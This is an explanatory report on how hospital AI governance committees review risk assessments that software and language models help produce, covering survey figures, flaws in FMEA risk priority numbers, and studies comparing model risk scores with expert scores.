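# Human review of automated AI risk assessments in healthcare governance committees

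## How health organisations review AI tools and where automation enters

Hospitals and health systems use governance committees to review artificial intelligence (AI) tools and to approve, restrict or refuse their use, or to advise whoever makes that decision. Committee members work from a risk assessment, a document that lists what could go wrong with a tool in a given use, how serious and likely each harm is, and what reduces it. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can now produce part of this document, as can simpler workflow and monitoring software. Human review of automated risk assessments means that people check what the software produces before the organisation relies on it.

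### Committees and their members

In *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) collected guidance on bringing AI into clinical use. That guidance generally recommends that governance committees include data scientists, AI developers, clinicians, experts in ethics and law, and patient representatives. Actual committees seem to lean towards the technology side. In a survey of 51 healthcare organisations, reported in Censinet's press release *AI Adoption Survey Reveals Healthcare's Governance Gap And Drive Toward Agentic Usage* (2025), 63% of committees included the chief information officer and 45% included the chief medical information officer, usually a doctor who oversees clinical software. Someone from ethics or bioethics sat on 25%, well behind legal and risk management, and the release gives no figure for patients.

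Large health systems often split the work among several bodies. At Johns Hopkins Medicine (2025), a Responsible AI Council of internal and external experts oversees clinical, imaging and operations subcouncils. At Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, an AI Executive Committee oversees all the other committees and an AI Review Board handles individual requests, according to the group's *Governance and Safety*. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey divides the work among a steering committee, a clinical advisory group and a working group on AI and automation.

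The people who want an AI tool should not also be responsible for checking it. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, assigns these jobs to separate teams. A deployment team proposes the tool and includes a "business owner", who knows the clinical work it will affect, and a "technology owner", who knows the tool. A governance team oversees the deployment and should, where possible, share no members with the deployment team. A governance body above both teams writes the rules they follow. The white paper draws on a workshop and on conversations with health-system leaders, so it describes what informed people recommend and what some hospitals do. It states that no set of organisational practices for keeping patients safe around clinical AI has yet been widely adopted.

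### From request to monitoring

A request for an AI tool usually starts with a form. Mount Sinai collects ideas through an AI intake form in ServiceNow, a widely used program for handling IT requests. Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, uses the same ServiceNow intake for AI as for other technology. According to This Week Health, Geisinger picks out the requests that may involve AI, weighs their likely benefits and risks, and assigns each a risk tier, which determines how much review the tool receives. Slightly more than half are rated low risk and get only a light review. Tools that involve patient-facing decisions or run with less human oversight get a more rigorous evaluation and need a monitoring plan.

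A tool that needs full review next undergoes a risk assessment. In Joyce and colleagues' procedure, the deployment team writes the first version. The team states what the tool is for, lists the known risks by severity and likelihood, proposes a safeguard for each, and reports how the tool performed in local testing. It also sets the thresholds at which someone must act once the tool is running, plans how to switch the tool off without disrupting care, and names the people responsible. The governance team then works out which questions the tool raises, checks the answers, asks for more information or changes, and reports to the governance body. Organisations differ in who has the authority to approve the result.

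Bryan Health, one of the systems the white paper describes, divides the assessment among specialists. A central workgroup first decides whether a proposal needs review in every domain. If it does, five groups (clinical, IT and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics) each apply their own 12-question assessment, for a total of 60 questions per tool. The workgroup merges the findings into a single risk profile and returns it to the people who will install the tool.

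After approving a tool, the organisation enters it in an inventory, tracks its performance and any safety events, and may review it again when the vendor changes it. This follow-up seems to be weaker than the initial review. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), a report on a discussion among health IT leaders in Los Angeles, describes intake committees as nearly universal but oversight eighteen months after launch as much less settled. It also notes that intake can miss some tools, because when a vendor switches on an AI feature in business software the hospital already owns, a committee may never receive a request to review it.

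### Two meanings of "AI risk assessment"

The phrase "AI risk assessment" can mean an assessment of an AI tool or an assessment written by AI. A committee can assess an AI tool entirely by hand, with word-processor forms and a spreadsheet, and a language model can draft a risk assessment of something that has no AI in it, such as a building's fire safety. This report covers the overlap, where software helps people assess an AI tool.

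Hospitals also use the word "risk" in another sense, which causes confusion. Much clinical AI predicts what will happen to patients, such as how likely they are to develop sepsis or return to hospital. ASTP (2025), the US government's health IT office, reports that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. These models produce risk scores automatically, but the scores are about patients. A governance committee reviews such models as tools and does not use them to carry out the review. The growth in their use therefore indicates how much committees have to assess, but not how they assess it.

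Two lines of research fall within the overlap. *GAF-Guard* (2025) presents a system that uses language models to help identify an AI system's risks. The system uses an open-source library that gathers catalogues of AI risks and controls from IBM, MIT and the US standards institute NIST, describes them in a common scheme, and links related entries. A program can then use a description of an AI system to find candidate risks and possible controls for them. GAF-Guard is a general system and was not built for hospitals.

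The other line uses one language model to grade the output of another, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". A hospital that can pay clinicians to read only fifty AI-written visit summaries might use this method to score a thousand for accuracy, and the scores could then go into the risk assessment as evidence. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies of the method. In 36 of them, the judge was a GPT-family model. Thirty-six studies did not test the judge for bias, only one looked at fairness between demographic groups, and none checked whether the judge's scores stayed stable over time. The reviewers worry most that a judge and the model it grades may make the same mistakes, in which case the judge will give wrong output a good grade. These studies are research evaluations, not committee decisions, but a committee that receives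 such a score faces the same problem.

### Why committees automate: Inova and Mount Sinai

Health organisations automate AI review mainly because of the volume of tools. Jon McManus, chief data and AI officer at Inova, a health system in northern Virginia, told TechTarget that Inova has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month (*As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*). At that rate, Inova would add at least 144 in a year, about twice the number it uses now. McManus said the amount of AI "was starting to outpace our ability to deal with it by hand."

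The manual process used Word documents for vendor information and ethics assessments, which the leader sponsoring each tool filled in, and spreadsheets for the inventory. Vendors supplied performance reports, but each covered a single feature, so staff could not easily compare tools. The review workload may grow even faster. McManus told HealthTech (2026) that Inova is working out how to let 2,000 of its people safely build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to solve "20,000 problems". Even a small fraction of that number would overwhelm a committee that reads every request.

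Inova worked with Signal 1, a Toronto company, to develop a platform for managing AI tools. Becker's Hospital Review's *How Inova Health plans to strengthen AI oversight* lists its functions as a view of all AI tools in use or under review, automated monitoring with alerts, tracking of financial return, and suggestions for improving generative tools. Healthcare Innovation's *How Inova Health Chose an AI Management Platform* (2026) adds standardised tools for evaluating applications. At first, Inova's teams chose measures for each tool separately, which was slow. Inova and Signal 1 then wrote baseline sets of measures for different types of AI. The set for models that sort cases into two categories measures how accurately they separate them, and the set for text-generating tools measures whether their output is complete and supported by its source. Staff adjust the set for each use.

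McManus estimates that these baseline sets cover about 95% of what a team typically needs to monitor an application. McManus is an executive whose organisation helped build the product, and the estimate applies to monitoring measures, not to the share of a risk assessment that software can complete. The remaining 5% may matter more than its size suggests, since it would include the features specific to one hospital's use of a tool.

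Mount Sinai has more than 100 live AI uses, about a third of them built in-house. The rest include features of its electronic health record, imaging tools, and billing and back-office applications. A dedicated team, the AI assurance lab, tests higher-risk tools before deployment and monitors them afterwards. It checks performance, bias and possible unintended harm, and makes a recommendation to the AI governance team. TechTarget calls the lab independent. That seems to mean independent of the teams proposing tools, because Mount Sinai says the lab's sponsors include the group's digital technology department, which also runs AI governance.

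This kind of testing takes a lot of labour. For one tool, staff may have to map the clinical workflow, design an evaluation, configure and run the tests, and set up monitoring. Mount Sinai is therefore trying the same platform, though Signal 1 announced only that the hospital group "will evaluate" it. Six weeks into the project, the lab was starting with four different technologies, including a generative feature for patient messages, an in-house predictive model and an imaging application. Mount Sinai will compare the platform with its existing process on quality and staff time before deciding how far to expand. "We can't yet automate that full process," said Robbie Freeman, Mount Sinai's chief digital transformation officer, but he expects the software to reduce the time and effort each tool takes.

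Both organisations use the software mostly at either end of the review process, to keep the inventory and to monitor tools after launch. Mount Sinai's trial also uses it to design and run tests, which produce the evidence that goes into a risk assessment. Neither organisation has described using a language model to write the assessment its committee reads. NewYork-Presbyterian, another large health system, has also worked with Signal 1 on the platform's design, with an emphasis on management and monitoring.

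### How common committees and automation are

The most cited figures on this question come from a 2025 survey by the foundation of the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives (CHIME), which Censinet announced. Of the 51 organisations surveyed, 84% had an AI governance committee and 59% had a formal, documented process that required approval before an AI tool was used. At least a quarter therefore had a committee but no such process.

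The other well-known figure, 10%, often changes meaning as people repeat it. Davis (2026), in *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, writes that 84% of US health systems have a steering committee and only 10% keep an automated inventory of their AI tools. Censinet reported that five of its 51 respondents use automated product monitoring to detect AI capabilities. This monitoring finds AI inside products, and an organisation could lack it and still keep a good inventory. Far more respondents rely on informal discovery (51%) or vendors' release notes (51%). The 51 respondents also do not represent all US health systems. Even if they were a random sample, five out of 51 would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 21%.

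Censinet has an interest in these numbers because it sells software that automates risk management for healthcare organisations. Its chief executive uses the release to warn against "manual spreadsheets". The CHIME Foundation consists of healthcare IT companies and professional services firms. The full survey is available through a contact form on Censinet's page, *Download the CHIME AI Adoption Survey*. None of this makes the figures wrong, but I would rely more on the committee figure than on the claim that only automation can close a dangerous gap.

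The Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA) surveyed health-system finance leaders in the second quarter of 2025, and Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports that 70% had some kind of AI governance process. Drawing on 233 responses, HFMA classed only 18% as having a mature AI programme, which it defines as a later-stage governance structure together with an AI strategy that is complete or evolving. More than 80% of all respondents lacked the resources to implement AI tools. The 70% is not directly comparable with CHIME's 84% because the surveys asked different questions, but both suggest that most large organisations have some governance structure and that far fewer have the staff and procedures to run it well.

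UPMC, a health system in Pittsburgh, and the research firm KLAS surveyed a small sample of leaders, described in UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) as "more than two dozen". Of these, 92% said they test outside vendors' AI tools before deployment, while 44% had a dedicated platform or environment for doing so, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UPMC, KLAS Research study examines AI adoption trends, governance barriers*.

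### What the governance frameworks cover

Two systematic reviews from 2026 agree that a committee should draw on several disciplines, but on little else about its structure. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, found 19 frameworks that all stress multidisciplinary bodies, but the roles they gave each participant varied too much for the reviewers to combine. Hussein and colleagues analysed 29 articles (their abstract says 35 frameworks) and found a recurring call for one overarching body, in some versions an executive committee with specialised subpanels. Their five-level model adapts the structure to an organisation's resources, from no formal structure at Level 1, through a basic committee of clinical and IT staff at Level 2, to an executive AI officer with subcommittees at Level 4. There is little evidence that any of these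 structures works better than another. Hussein and colleagues call for randomised trials to test this, and 17 of the 19 frameworks in the other review scored three or less out of seven on whether an organisation could put them into practice.

The two reviews contain almost nothing about automated assessment. Seventeen of the 19 frameworks that Alami and colleagues examined include risk assessment and management, but the reviewers describe none in which software drafts the assessment or scores the risks. The closest feature in Hussein and colleagues' model is real-time monitoring with automated alerts at Level 4, which applies to tools that a committee has already approved. Joyce and colleagues likewise mention "AI checking AI" only as a possible way to detect problems after deployment. The gap is partly due to timing, since Hussein and colleagues included nothing published after 2024, and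 13 of Alami and colleagues' 19 frameworks date from 2022 to 2024. The MedJUDGE framework, proposed in the scoping review of language-model judges, comes closest to filling the gap. It sets out checks on the automated judge's validity, safety and accountability, with three tiers of clinical risk. However, it remains a conceptual proposal for evaluating the judge and does not specify how a committee should review the judge's output.

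## What an automated risk finding is

An automated risk finding is a single software-generated statement about an AI tool's risk, such as a note that a safeguard is missing, a description of a possible failure or a severity score. A full finding has five parts: a passage from a source document, a claim the software draws from it, a hazard the claim relates to, scores for the severity and likelihood of the harm, and a recommendation. If a product shows only the scores and the recommendation, a reviewer cannot tell what they are based on.

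### How each part can be wrong

A hypothetical hospital committee is deciding whether to allow an ambient AI scribe, a tool that records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a visit note for the clinician to edit and sign. In the file it sends to the hospital, the vendor writes that it is committed to equity. Software processes the file, quotes this passage, and reports that the vendor tested the tool's performance across patient groups. The quotation is accurate, but the claim is false because the passage states only a commitment and doesn't describe a test.

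A finding can also contain a sound recommendation with a false citation. Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy*, built a chatbot that suggests how to prevent errors in radiation treatment. When the team asked what to do if staff failed to report a patient's pacemaker, it suggested standard intake forms, checklists and alerts in the medical record. The team judged these measures plausible, but the chatbot had attributed them to the wrong sections of a professional guideline. All seven answers that the team formally evaluated contained invented or over-specific details, though seven answers are too few to estimate an error rate.

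Sometimes the passage is accurate but is about a different company or product. An August 2026 update to Vanguard-MAS, a vendor-assessment program described by United Nations University, added an identity check that rejects findings about other companies or products that share the vendor's name, such as a WordPress theme.

The scores given to a real hazard may be doubtful. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) found that experts accepted many of the hazards that language models proposed but scored them much lower than the models had. The recommendation can also be inadequate, even when the hazard is real and the scores are sensible. Suppose the software correctly reports that the visit-note tool may be less accurate for some patients, scores the hazard sensibly, and recommends that clinicians read each draft carefully.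 Careful reading may catch mistakes in individual notes, but it will not show that mistakes are more common when patients speak through an interpreter.

A reviewer therefore has to check the parts one at a time. One correct part is weak evidence for the others.

### Four jobs for software

Software can extract facts from vendor documents, apply fixed rules, propose hazards, or score them. A single product may do all four, and each task needs a different check.

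When software extracts a fact, the reviewer should open the passage it came from and confirm that the passage supports the claim and concerns the product and version under review. For a claim about testing, the passage should show who ran the test, on which patients, and with what result. If the software reports that the vendor supplied no evidence, the reviewer should check that too, because the software may have missed an appendix.

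People write the fixed rules, and the software only applies them. For example, a hospital might decide that any tool storing patient data without a signed privacy contract gets a finding. The same input always gives the same output, so the reviewer can focus on whether the input is true and whether the rule suits the case.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), which covers ambient listening tools, has definitions that a hospital could turn into such rules. It sorts AI tools into four levels of impact. A tool has Medium impact if it supports decisions while people keep full control and review all its output, and High impact if it substantially influences important clinical or financial decisions. A rule based on these definitions could put the visit-note tool at Medium because the request form states that clinicians review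 every draft. If clinicians sign drafts unread, the software has applied the rule correctly to a false input. The word "substantially" causes another difficulty, because deciding whether an influence is substantial takes judgement, even if the program's output looks like the result of a rule. Ed Gaudet, who co-led work on the guide, is chief executive of the software vendor Censinet.

Proposing hazards is more open-ended. A language model receives a description of the tool and lists ways it could fail, and the reviewer has to decide which of these could happen in their hospital. Nair and colleagues collected 190 candidate hazards from four models for a system that plans radiation treatment. They removed 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79. One of the rejected hazards involved MRI scans, although the system works from CT scans.

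Finding what the list omits is harder, because the reviewer has no statement to check, but past incidents can help. Two English hospital teams listed hazards for two antibiotics without using any software, and *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared these hazards with 22 incidents that staff had reported. Nine incidents were of types that neither team had listed, and seven of those involved omitted doses. A reviewer can also compare the list with known types of failure. For AI scribes, *Beyond human ears* distinguishes fabrications, such as an examination that never took place, from omissions and misinterpretations. A list for the visit-note tool that covered only fabrications would be incomplete.

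To check a score, the reviewer needs the definition of the scale and the evidence behind the number. The Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Inherent risk assessment*, Australian government guidance that is not specific to health, advises assessors to document the evidence or assumptions behind each severity rating and to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree. Software can follow the same advice only if its designers make it report uncertainty, which a single number from 1 to 10 does not show.

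### FMEA and the risk priority number

Many of these scores come from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that healthcare adopted from the aerospace and car industries in the early 1990s. A failure mode is one way a step in a process can go wrong. As Shebl and colleagues describe FMEA, a team from several professions chooses a process, usually a high-risk one, and draws it as a flowchart. The team lists the possible failures with their causes and effects, scores each failure, and recommends actions to prevent the failures or make them less likely.

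The team gives each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies them to get the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability

Severity is how serious the harm would be, and occurrence is how likely the failure is. Detectability is how likely someone is to notice the failure, but a higher score means the failure is harder to detect. In *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* (Waseem, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2025), a score of 1 to 3 means easy to detect and 10 means almost undetectable. A language model or a tired reviewer could easily reverse the scale, because high detectability gets a low score. Waseem and colleagues correctly score the detectability of data integrity failures at about 3 and describe it as "moderate to high", and Nair and colleagues correctly describe a failure with a score of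 9 as having particularly low detectability.

The failure with the score of 9 comes from the radiation planning system. Staff assume the system has already done all the quality checks, so nobody does them by hand. The expert team scored the failure 8 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 9 for detectability, which gives an RPN of 8 × 5 × 9 = 360. That was the highest of the 79 hazards and well above 125, the high-risk threshold the team took from an earlier study. If the hospital added an alert that made skipped checks easy to notice, and the detectability score fell to 3, the RPN would fall to 120. That is below the threshold, although the failure would be as harmful and as frequent as before.

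### Why the product can mislead

The three scores are ordinal, meaning they rank items without fixing the distance between ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues consider the RPN mathematically invalid because it multiplies the scores as if they showed how much worse one rating is than another.

Suppose hazard A scores 8 × 3 × 8 = 192 and hazard B scores 4 × 7 × 7 = 196, where the first number is severity, so B ranks higher. Suppose we then relabel the top of the severity scale so that 8 becomes 9, 9 becomes 9.5, and 10 stays the same. The severity levels stay in the same order, so the new labels carry the same information. But A now scores 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 and outranks B only because the labels changed, even though the hazards are the same.

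Very different hazards can also receive the same number. The three scores can combine in 1,000 ways but yield only 120 different products, and 24 of the combinations give 72. Two of those 24 combinations appear among the ten highest-scoring hazards in Nair and colleagues' study. The experts rated staff not fully understanding the training material or operating procedure (9 × 8 × 1) as very serious, frequent and easy to detect. They rated a user importing an older draft of a treatment plan (6 × 2 × 6) as less serious, rare and moderately hard to detect. A committee that sees only "72" cannot tell these hazards apart, though they need quite different safeguards.

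The same small disagreement over a score can change one hazard's risk priority number (RPN) more than another's. Shebl and colleagues compare two hazards that both have an RPN of 192. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first hazard's RPN, from 3 × 8 × 8 to 4 × 8 × 8. The same change adds only 24 to the RPN of the second, more severe hazard, from 8 × 3 × 8 to 9 × 3 × 8.

Thresholds make the problem worse. With a cut-off of 125, a hazard of maximum severity that scored 10 × 3 × 4 = 120 would not be classed as high-risk, while a moderate hazard that scored 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 would be. *Proactive risk assessment and nursing risk management in chemotherapy drugs* acknowledges that, in its own hospital analysis, a severe but rare event could score about the same as a milder, more common one. It still found the RPN useful for comparing risks before and after a change.

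I would not discard FMEA over this, since Shebl and colleagues found that it helps a team understand a process, and their objection to multiplying the scores does not apply to the list of failures. But a reviewer should see the three scores beside the product, and should look at every hazard with a high severity score, whatever its RPN. Reviewers can't do this if the software prints only the product.

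### From passage to score in the visit-note example

The table below compares the hypothetical finding for the visit-note tool with one a careful expert might write from the same file. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Part | Automated finding | Careful expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage | The company is committed to equity | The same passage |
| Claim | The vendor tested performance across patient groups | The file contains no results by patient group |
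| Hazard | Notes are less accurate for some groups | The same hazard |
| Severity × occurrence × detectability | 7 × 2 × 3 = 42 | 7 × 5 × 8 = 280 |
| Recommendation | Approve with routine monitoring | Obtain or produce results by group before approval |

The severity score is the same in both columns because testing does not change how much harm a bad note can do. The false claim lowers the other two scores. If the vendor had tested across groups, it would probably have found and fixed the largest differences, so the software rates the failure as unlikely. The claim also suggests that someone is measuring these differences, so the software rates them as easy to detect. These lower scores cut the RPN to less than a sixth of the expert's figure. The result is a false-low rating, which puts a hazard in a lower risk category than a careful expert review would.

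The error is easy to miss because it is in the inference from the passage to the claim. The quotation is in the vendor's file, the hazard is sensible, and the multiplication is correct, so a reviewer who checks only those will approve the finding. The sentence about equity may also have been dropped by the time the committee sees "42".

The hazard is realistic. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports that, in simulated visits in English and Spanish, AI scribes carried interpreters' errors into the notes. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites research that found speech-recognition error rates twice as high for Black speakers. However, speech recognition is only one component of a scribe, and Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, warns that such results are not direct evidence of inequity in the finished notes. Ekstrom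 examined six published evaluations of AI scribes in real use and found none that reported results by language and demographic group. Some organisations may have tested this without publishing the results, but the hospital does not know how often the failure occurs. The expert's occurrence score of 5 is therefore a judgement under uncertainty, and the Australian guidance would favour a higher score if the assessors were undecided.

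Ekstrom also proposes that a proper test start by measuring word error rates by language, accent and dialect, then check whether the tool attributes statements to the right speaker, and finally count the clinical details it leaves out. A vendor passage that reported such results by patient group would support the software's claim.

A general accuracy figure would not show that the vendor had tested performance across patient groups, though it might look more convincing than a statement of values. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences that found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% in notes written by language models. If the vendor's file contained figures like these, the software could again report that the vendor had tested across patient groups, this time based on real data. But an average error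 rate can be low even when the rate is much higher among patients who need an interpreter, especially if the test included few or none of them.

### How one commercial product produces scores and reasons

Censinet's *AI Governance* describes a commercial system that combines several of these jobs. According to the page, the system gives every product in a hospital's inventory a risk score before anyone begins an assessment. It calculates the score from information Censinet already has about the product, without a completed questionnaire, and staff can use the score to decide which products to assess first. The page does not give the formula.

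The system also labels each product as AI-capable, not AI-capable or unknown. Censinet (2026) states that the label draws on past questionnaires and public updates from vendors, and that the system shows the evidence and logic behind it. A reviewer can compare the label with its evidence. To check the risk score in the same way, the reviewer would need to know which facts went into it and how much each counted.

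Another component, the Assessor Agent, works on vendor risk assessments once the vendor has answered the questionnaire. Censinet's *Best practices for conducting third-party risk assessments with the Assessor Agent* explains that the agent fills in a section on data and access from the hospital's request form and the vendor's answers. It adds findings to a corrective action plan, summarises documents such as security test results, and drafts a summary report. It also recommends removing findings that may not apply, based on how the hospital will use the product and on safeguards described in the vendor's answers and documents. A person then accepts, edits or removes findings and approves the result.

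Hospitals can also configure their own findings, which seem to work as fixed rules. Censinet's *Assessor Agent FAQs* says that the system will still apply these findings and that the agent will never remove them. A recommendation to remove any other finding deserves as much checking as a new finding. In the visit-note example, software that can recommend removals might treat the equity statement as a safeguard and recommend deleting the hazard of uneven accuracy. If the reviewer agreed, the committee would receive an assessment that no longer included the hazard, so there would be no low score to question.

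Censinet recommends that users manually rerun the summary report after they change findings, notes or the section on data and access. A reviewer who corrects the claim about patient groups but skips this step could send the committee a summary that still contains the error.

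## How automated findings compare with expert judgement

No published study appears to have compared automated risk findings with the judgement of a hospital governance committee. The closest evidence comes from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, where Nair and colleagues used language models to propose and score hazards for an AI tool that plans radiation treatment. Other researchers have compared models with people on similar work, such as rating a vendor's security, appraising clinical guidelines or grading a chatbot's answers. Like risk assessment software, the models in these studies rate something on a scale, but the material, scales and errors differ.

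### New hazards for a radiotherapy planning tool

The tool, called the Radiation Planning Assistant, uses a patient's CT scan and a treatment order to produce a treatment plan for staff to check. Experts had already analysed its possible failures twice without language models, listing 68 for one type of cervical cancer plan and later 290 for automated planning more generally. Nair and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could find hazards those experts had overlooked.

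Their team included three medical physicists, three software developers and some quality assurance engineers, all with at least three years' experience of the tool. Each member chose one of four models (ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, phi4-reasoning-14B or OpenAI's oss-120B) and questioned it in their own way. For instance, one gave the model the user manual, while others asked about particular kinds of error, such as mistakes in data handling. Each member also had the model score the hazards it identified on the three components of the risk priority number (RPN).

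The team kept 79 of the models' 190 candidate hazards, and the earlier analyses had listed none of those 79. Team members then agreed on their own scores for each hazard without consulting the models' scores, though each member had probably seen the scores from the model they had used.

Only three of the 79 hazards passed the high-risk threshold of 125, and all three involve unclear responsibility. The skipped quality checks scored highest, with a risk priority number (RPN) of 360. In the second hazard, each person assumes that a colleague has validated the plan (256). In the third, nobody has the job of checking the outlines that the software draws on the scan (192). Biased output for specific ethnic groups came next, just below the threshold at 105.

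The highest-scoring hazard may not be entirely new. The earlier analysis with 290 failures already included staff skipping necessary physics checks because they trusted the automated plan too much. Nair and colleagues count theirs as a separate hazard because its cause is confusion about who does the checks. A committee could reasonably list the two together, but separating them has some practical use, because naming a person to do the checks would deal with the confusion but might not stop someone who trusts the plan too much from skipping them.

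The team showed the ten highest-scoring hazards to two groups of clinical users in South Africa. Most of these failures had not occurred in their practice. Both groups accepted that the top three could happen, but said that their physicists and oncologists already check each plan. They considered misconfigured user permissions unlikely in their clinics and were more concerned about someone accidentally exporting the wrong plan, although the experts had ranked a similar failure ninth. These comments suggest that the hazards are plausible, but do not show how often any of them occurs.

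The models' mean RPN was 110, against 36 for the experts. Severity and detectability account for the gap. The models gave a mean severity score of 7.3, against the experts' 4.1, and rated the failures as harder to detect, at 5.4 against 2.8. The models scored occurrence slightly lower, at 2.8 against 3.3.

The models' ranking of hazards would still be wrong even if every score were divided by three to bring the averages together. For two hazards picked at random, the models and the experts agreed on which was riskier only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nair and colleagues call this "modest agreement", which seems generous. A committee that had time for only ten hazards and picked them by the models' scores could easily leave out several that the experts would have put first.

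Some of the gap in the averages may come from the study's method. When models proposed the same hazard with different scores, the team kept the version with the higher RPN, which raised the models' average. The team also did not standardise the prompts, so it is unclear whether better instructions would have brought the scores closer. The experts may have tended to see the tool's failures as mild or easy to catch, because MD Anderson developed the tool and several team members worked on model development.

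Nobody measured how many hazards the models would miss, which is a more important limit for anyone who wants to replace an expert list. The team could have counted how many of the 290 known failures the models proposed without help. Instead, it removed known failures from the models' list and did not report how many there were. The 79 new hazards show that models can usefully add to an expert list, but a model working alone might omit many of the hazards that experts had already found.

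### Lower scores for a vendor's security

In a cybersecurity study by Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, five models gave lower risk scores than 50 professionals did. Both groups received the same file about a fictional technology company, containing the company's answers to 18 questions, one for each of the CIS Controls, a widely used set of security practices. They rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10. Each model rated the file five times in separate conversations, and the researchers averaged its scores.

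The mean was 1.94 for the models and 3.60 for the human participants. ChatGPT 5 was closest to the human mean at 2.92, followed by Llama 4 Scout (1.87), Claude Opus 4.1 (1.73), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.69) and DeepSeek V3.1 (1.50). The 32 participants in senior or specialist posts gave a mean of 3.87, and the other 18 gave 3.12.

Pinto and colleagues write that all the models scored significantly below both groups of people, but their test results contradict this for the comparison between ChatGPT 5 and the less senior group. The difference there was only 0.20 points, which chance could easily have produced (p = 0.319).

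The researchers wrote the company's answers to resemble typical vendor answers, which are mostly reassuring but admit some weaknesses. In one answer, the company says its hardware inventory is comprehensive and covers the vast majority of its equipment. The models gave this answer a mean risk of 1.18 and the people gave it 3.70, the widest gap among the 18 answers. Another answer admits that the software inventory is only about 85% complete and that staff update it by hand. The models gave this one a mean of 4.26 and the people gave it 5.50, though Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the risk slightly higher than the people did. The models may respond better to a stated weakness than to a reassuring answer that leaves something out, but 18 answers about one invented company are limited evidence.

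The models and people ranked the answers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.81 between their average scores. In the MD Anderson study, by contrast, the rankings barely matched. However, averaging over 50 people smooths out their disagreements, so a model would probably agree less closely with any one reviewer. The people's ratings had a standard deviation of 2.44 points, larger than the 1.66-point gap between the human and model averages.

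Nobody can say which scores were right because the company is fictional, so there are no real security breaches to compare them with. The researchers recruited volunteers through social networks and direct contacts, and only 21 of the 50 participants worked in information security. Most of the others worked in other areas of technology, such as infrastructure, software and data. The study measures how much the automated scores differ from professional opinion, which may itself be too cautious or not cautious enough.

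### Why the direction of error needs measuring for each task

A hospital that knew only the MD Anderson result might tell its reviewers that models exaggerate risk and that they should mark scores down. If its software scored vendors' answers as Pinto and colleagues' models did, the reviewers would lower scores that were already too low, and more tools would receive false-low ratings. A hospital that knew only the cybersecurity result might instead mark every score up. When its software proposed hazards, the committee would then spend its time on mild ones.

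The two studies differ in too many ways to show why the models overstated risk in one and understated it in the other. At MD Anderson, the models scored failures they had proposed themselves, whereas in the cybersecurity study they read a company's favourable account of its own practices. The fields, scales and human raters also differed. Both studies used Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Nair and colleagues do not report separate scores for each model, so it is unclear whether Gemini itself made opposite errors in the two studies.

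A hospital should measure the direction of its software's errors on each task by comparing the output with its own experts' scores on the kinds of documents it receives. A product that both proposes hazards and scores vendor questionnaires would need a separate measurement for each task. The cybersecurity study is the closer match for the questionnaires because its input is similar, so reviewers have more reason to suspect that those scores are too low than too high. This gives them reason to check low scores first, but it does not justify a fixed correction.

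### Higher marks for guidelines and research papers

Much of the work in a risk assessment is checking a document against a list of requirements. Researchers have tested models on a similar task, appraising clinical guidelines with an instrument called AGREE II. It has 23 items in six domains, including rigour of development and stakeholder involvement. In *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents* (2026), for example, four people separately rated each guideline from 1 to 7 on every item, and the researchers converted the totals for each domain into percentages. A higher score means a better guideline, so an appraiser who scores too high can make a weak guideline look sound.

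*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 studies of automation in guideline work. Two of them compared AGREE II scores from GPT-4o with scores from people, and in both the model gave higher scores on average. One, *Evaluating the Quality of Guidelines Using the AGREE II Tool* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), ran the model four times on 28 guidelines that people had already appraised, all about monitoring drug levels in patients. The other, by Wan and colleagues (2025), covered 54 documents on day surgery.

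Altammami and colleagues report a mean difference of 12.5% in the drug-monitoring study, but for a single guideline the model's score could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% below the human score to 56% above it. In the day-surgery study, the model's scores were 22 to 60 percentage points higher than the human scores, depending on the domain. The reviewers warn that the two sets of figures are not on a common scale, so they do not show that the model was more lenient about day surgery.

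The wide range matters because a committee usually decides about one tool at a time. Knowing that a model is 12.5% too generous on average would help someone who wanted an overall figure for hundreds of documents. It would be much less useful for a single vendor's file, where the error could be several times larger or be in the opposite direction.

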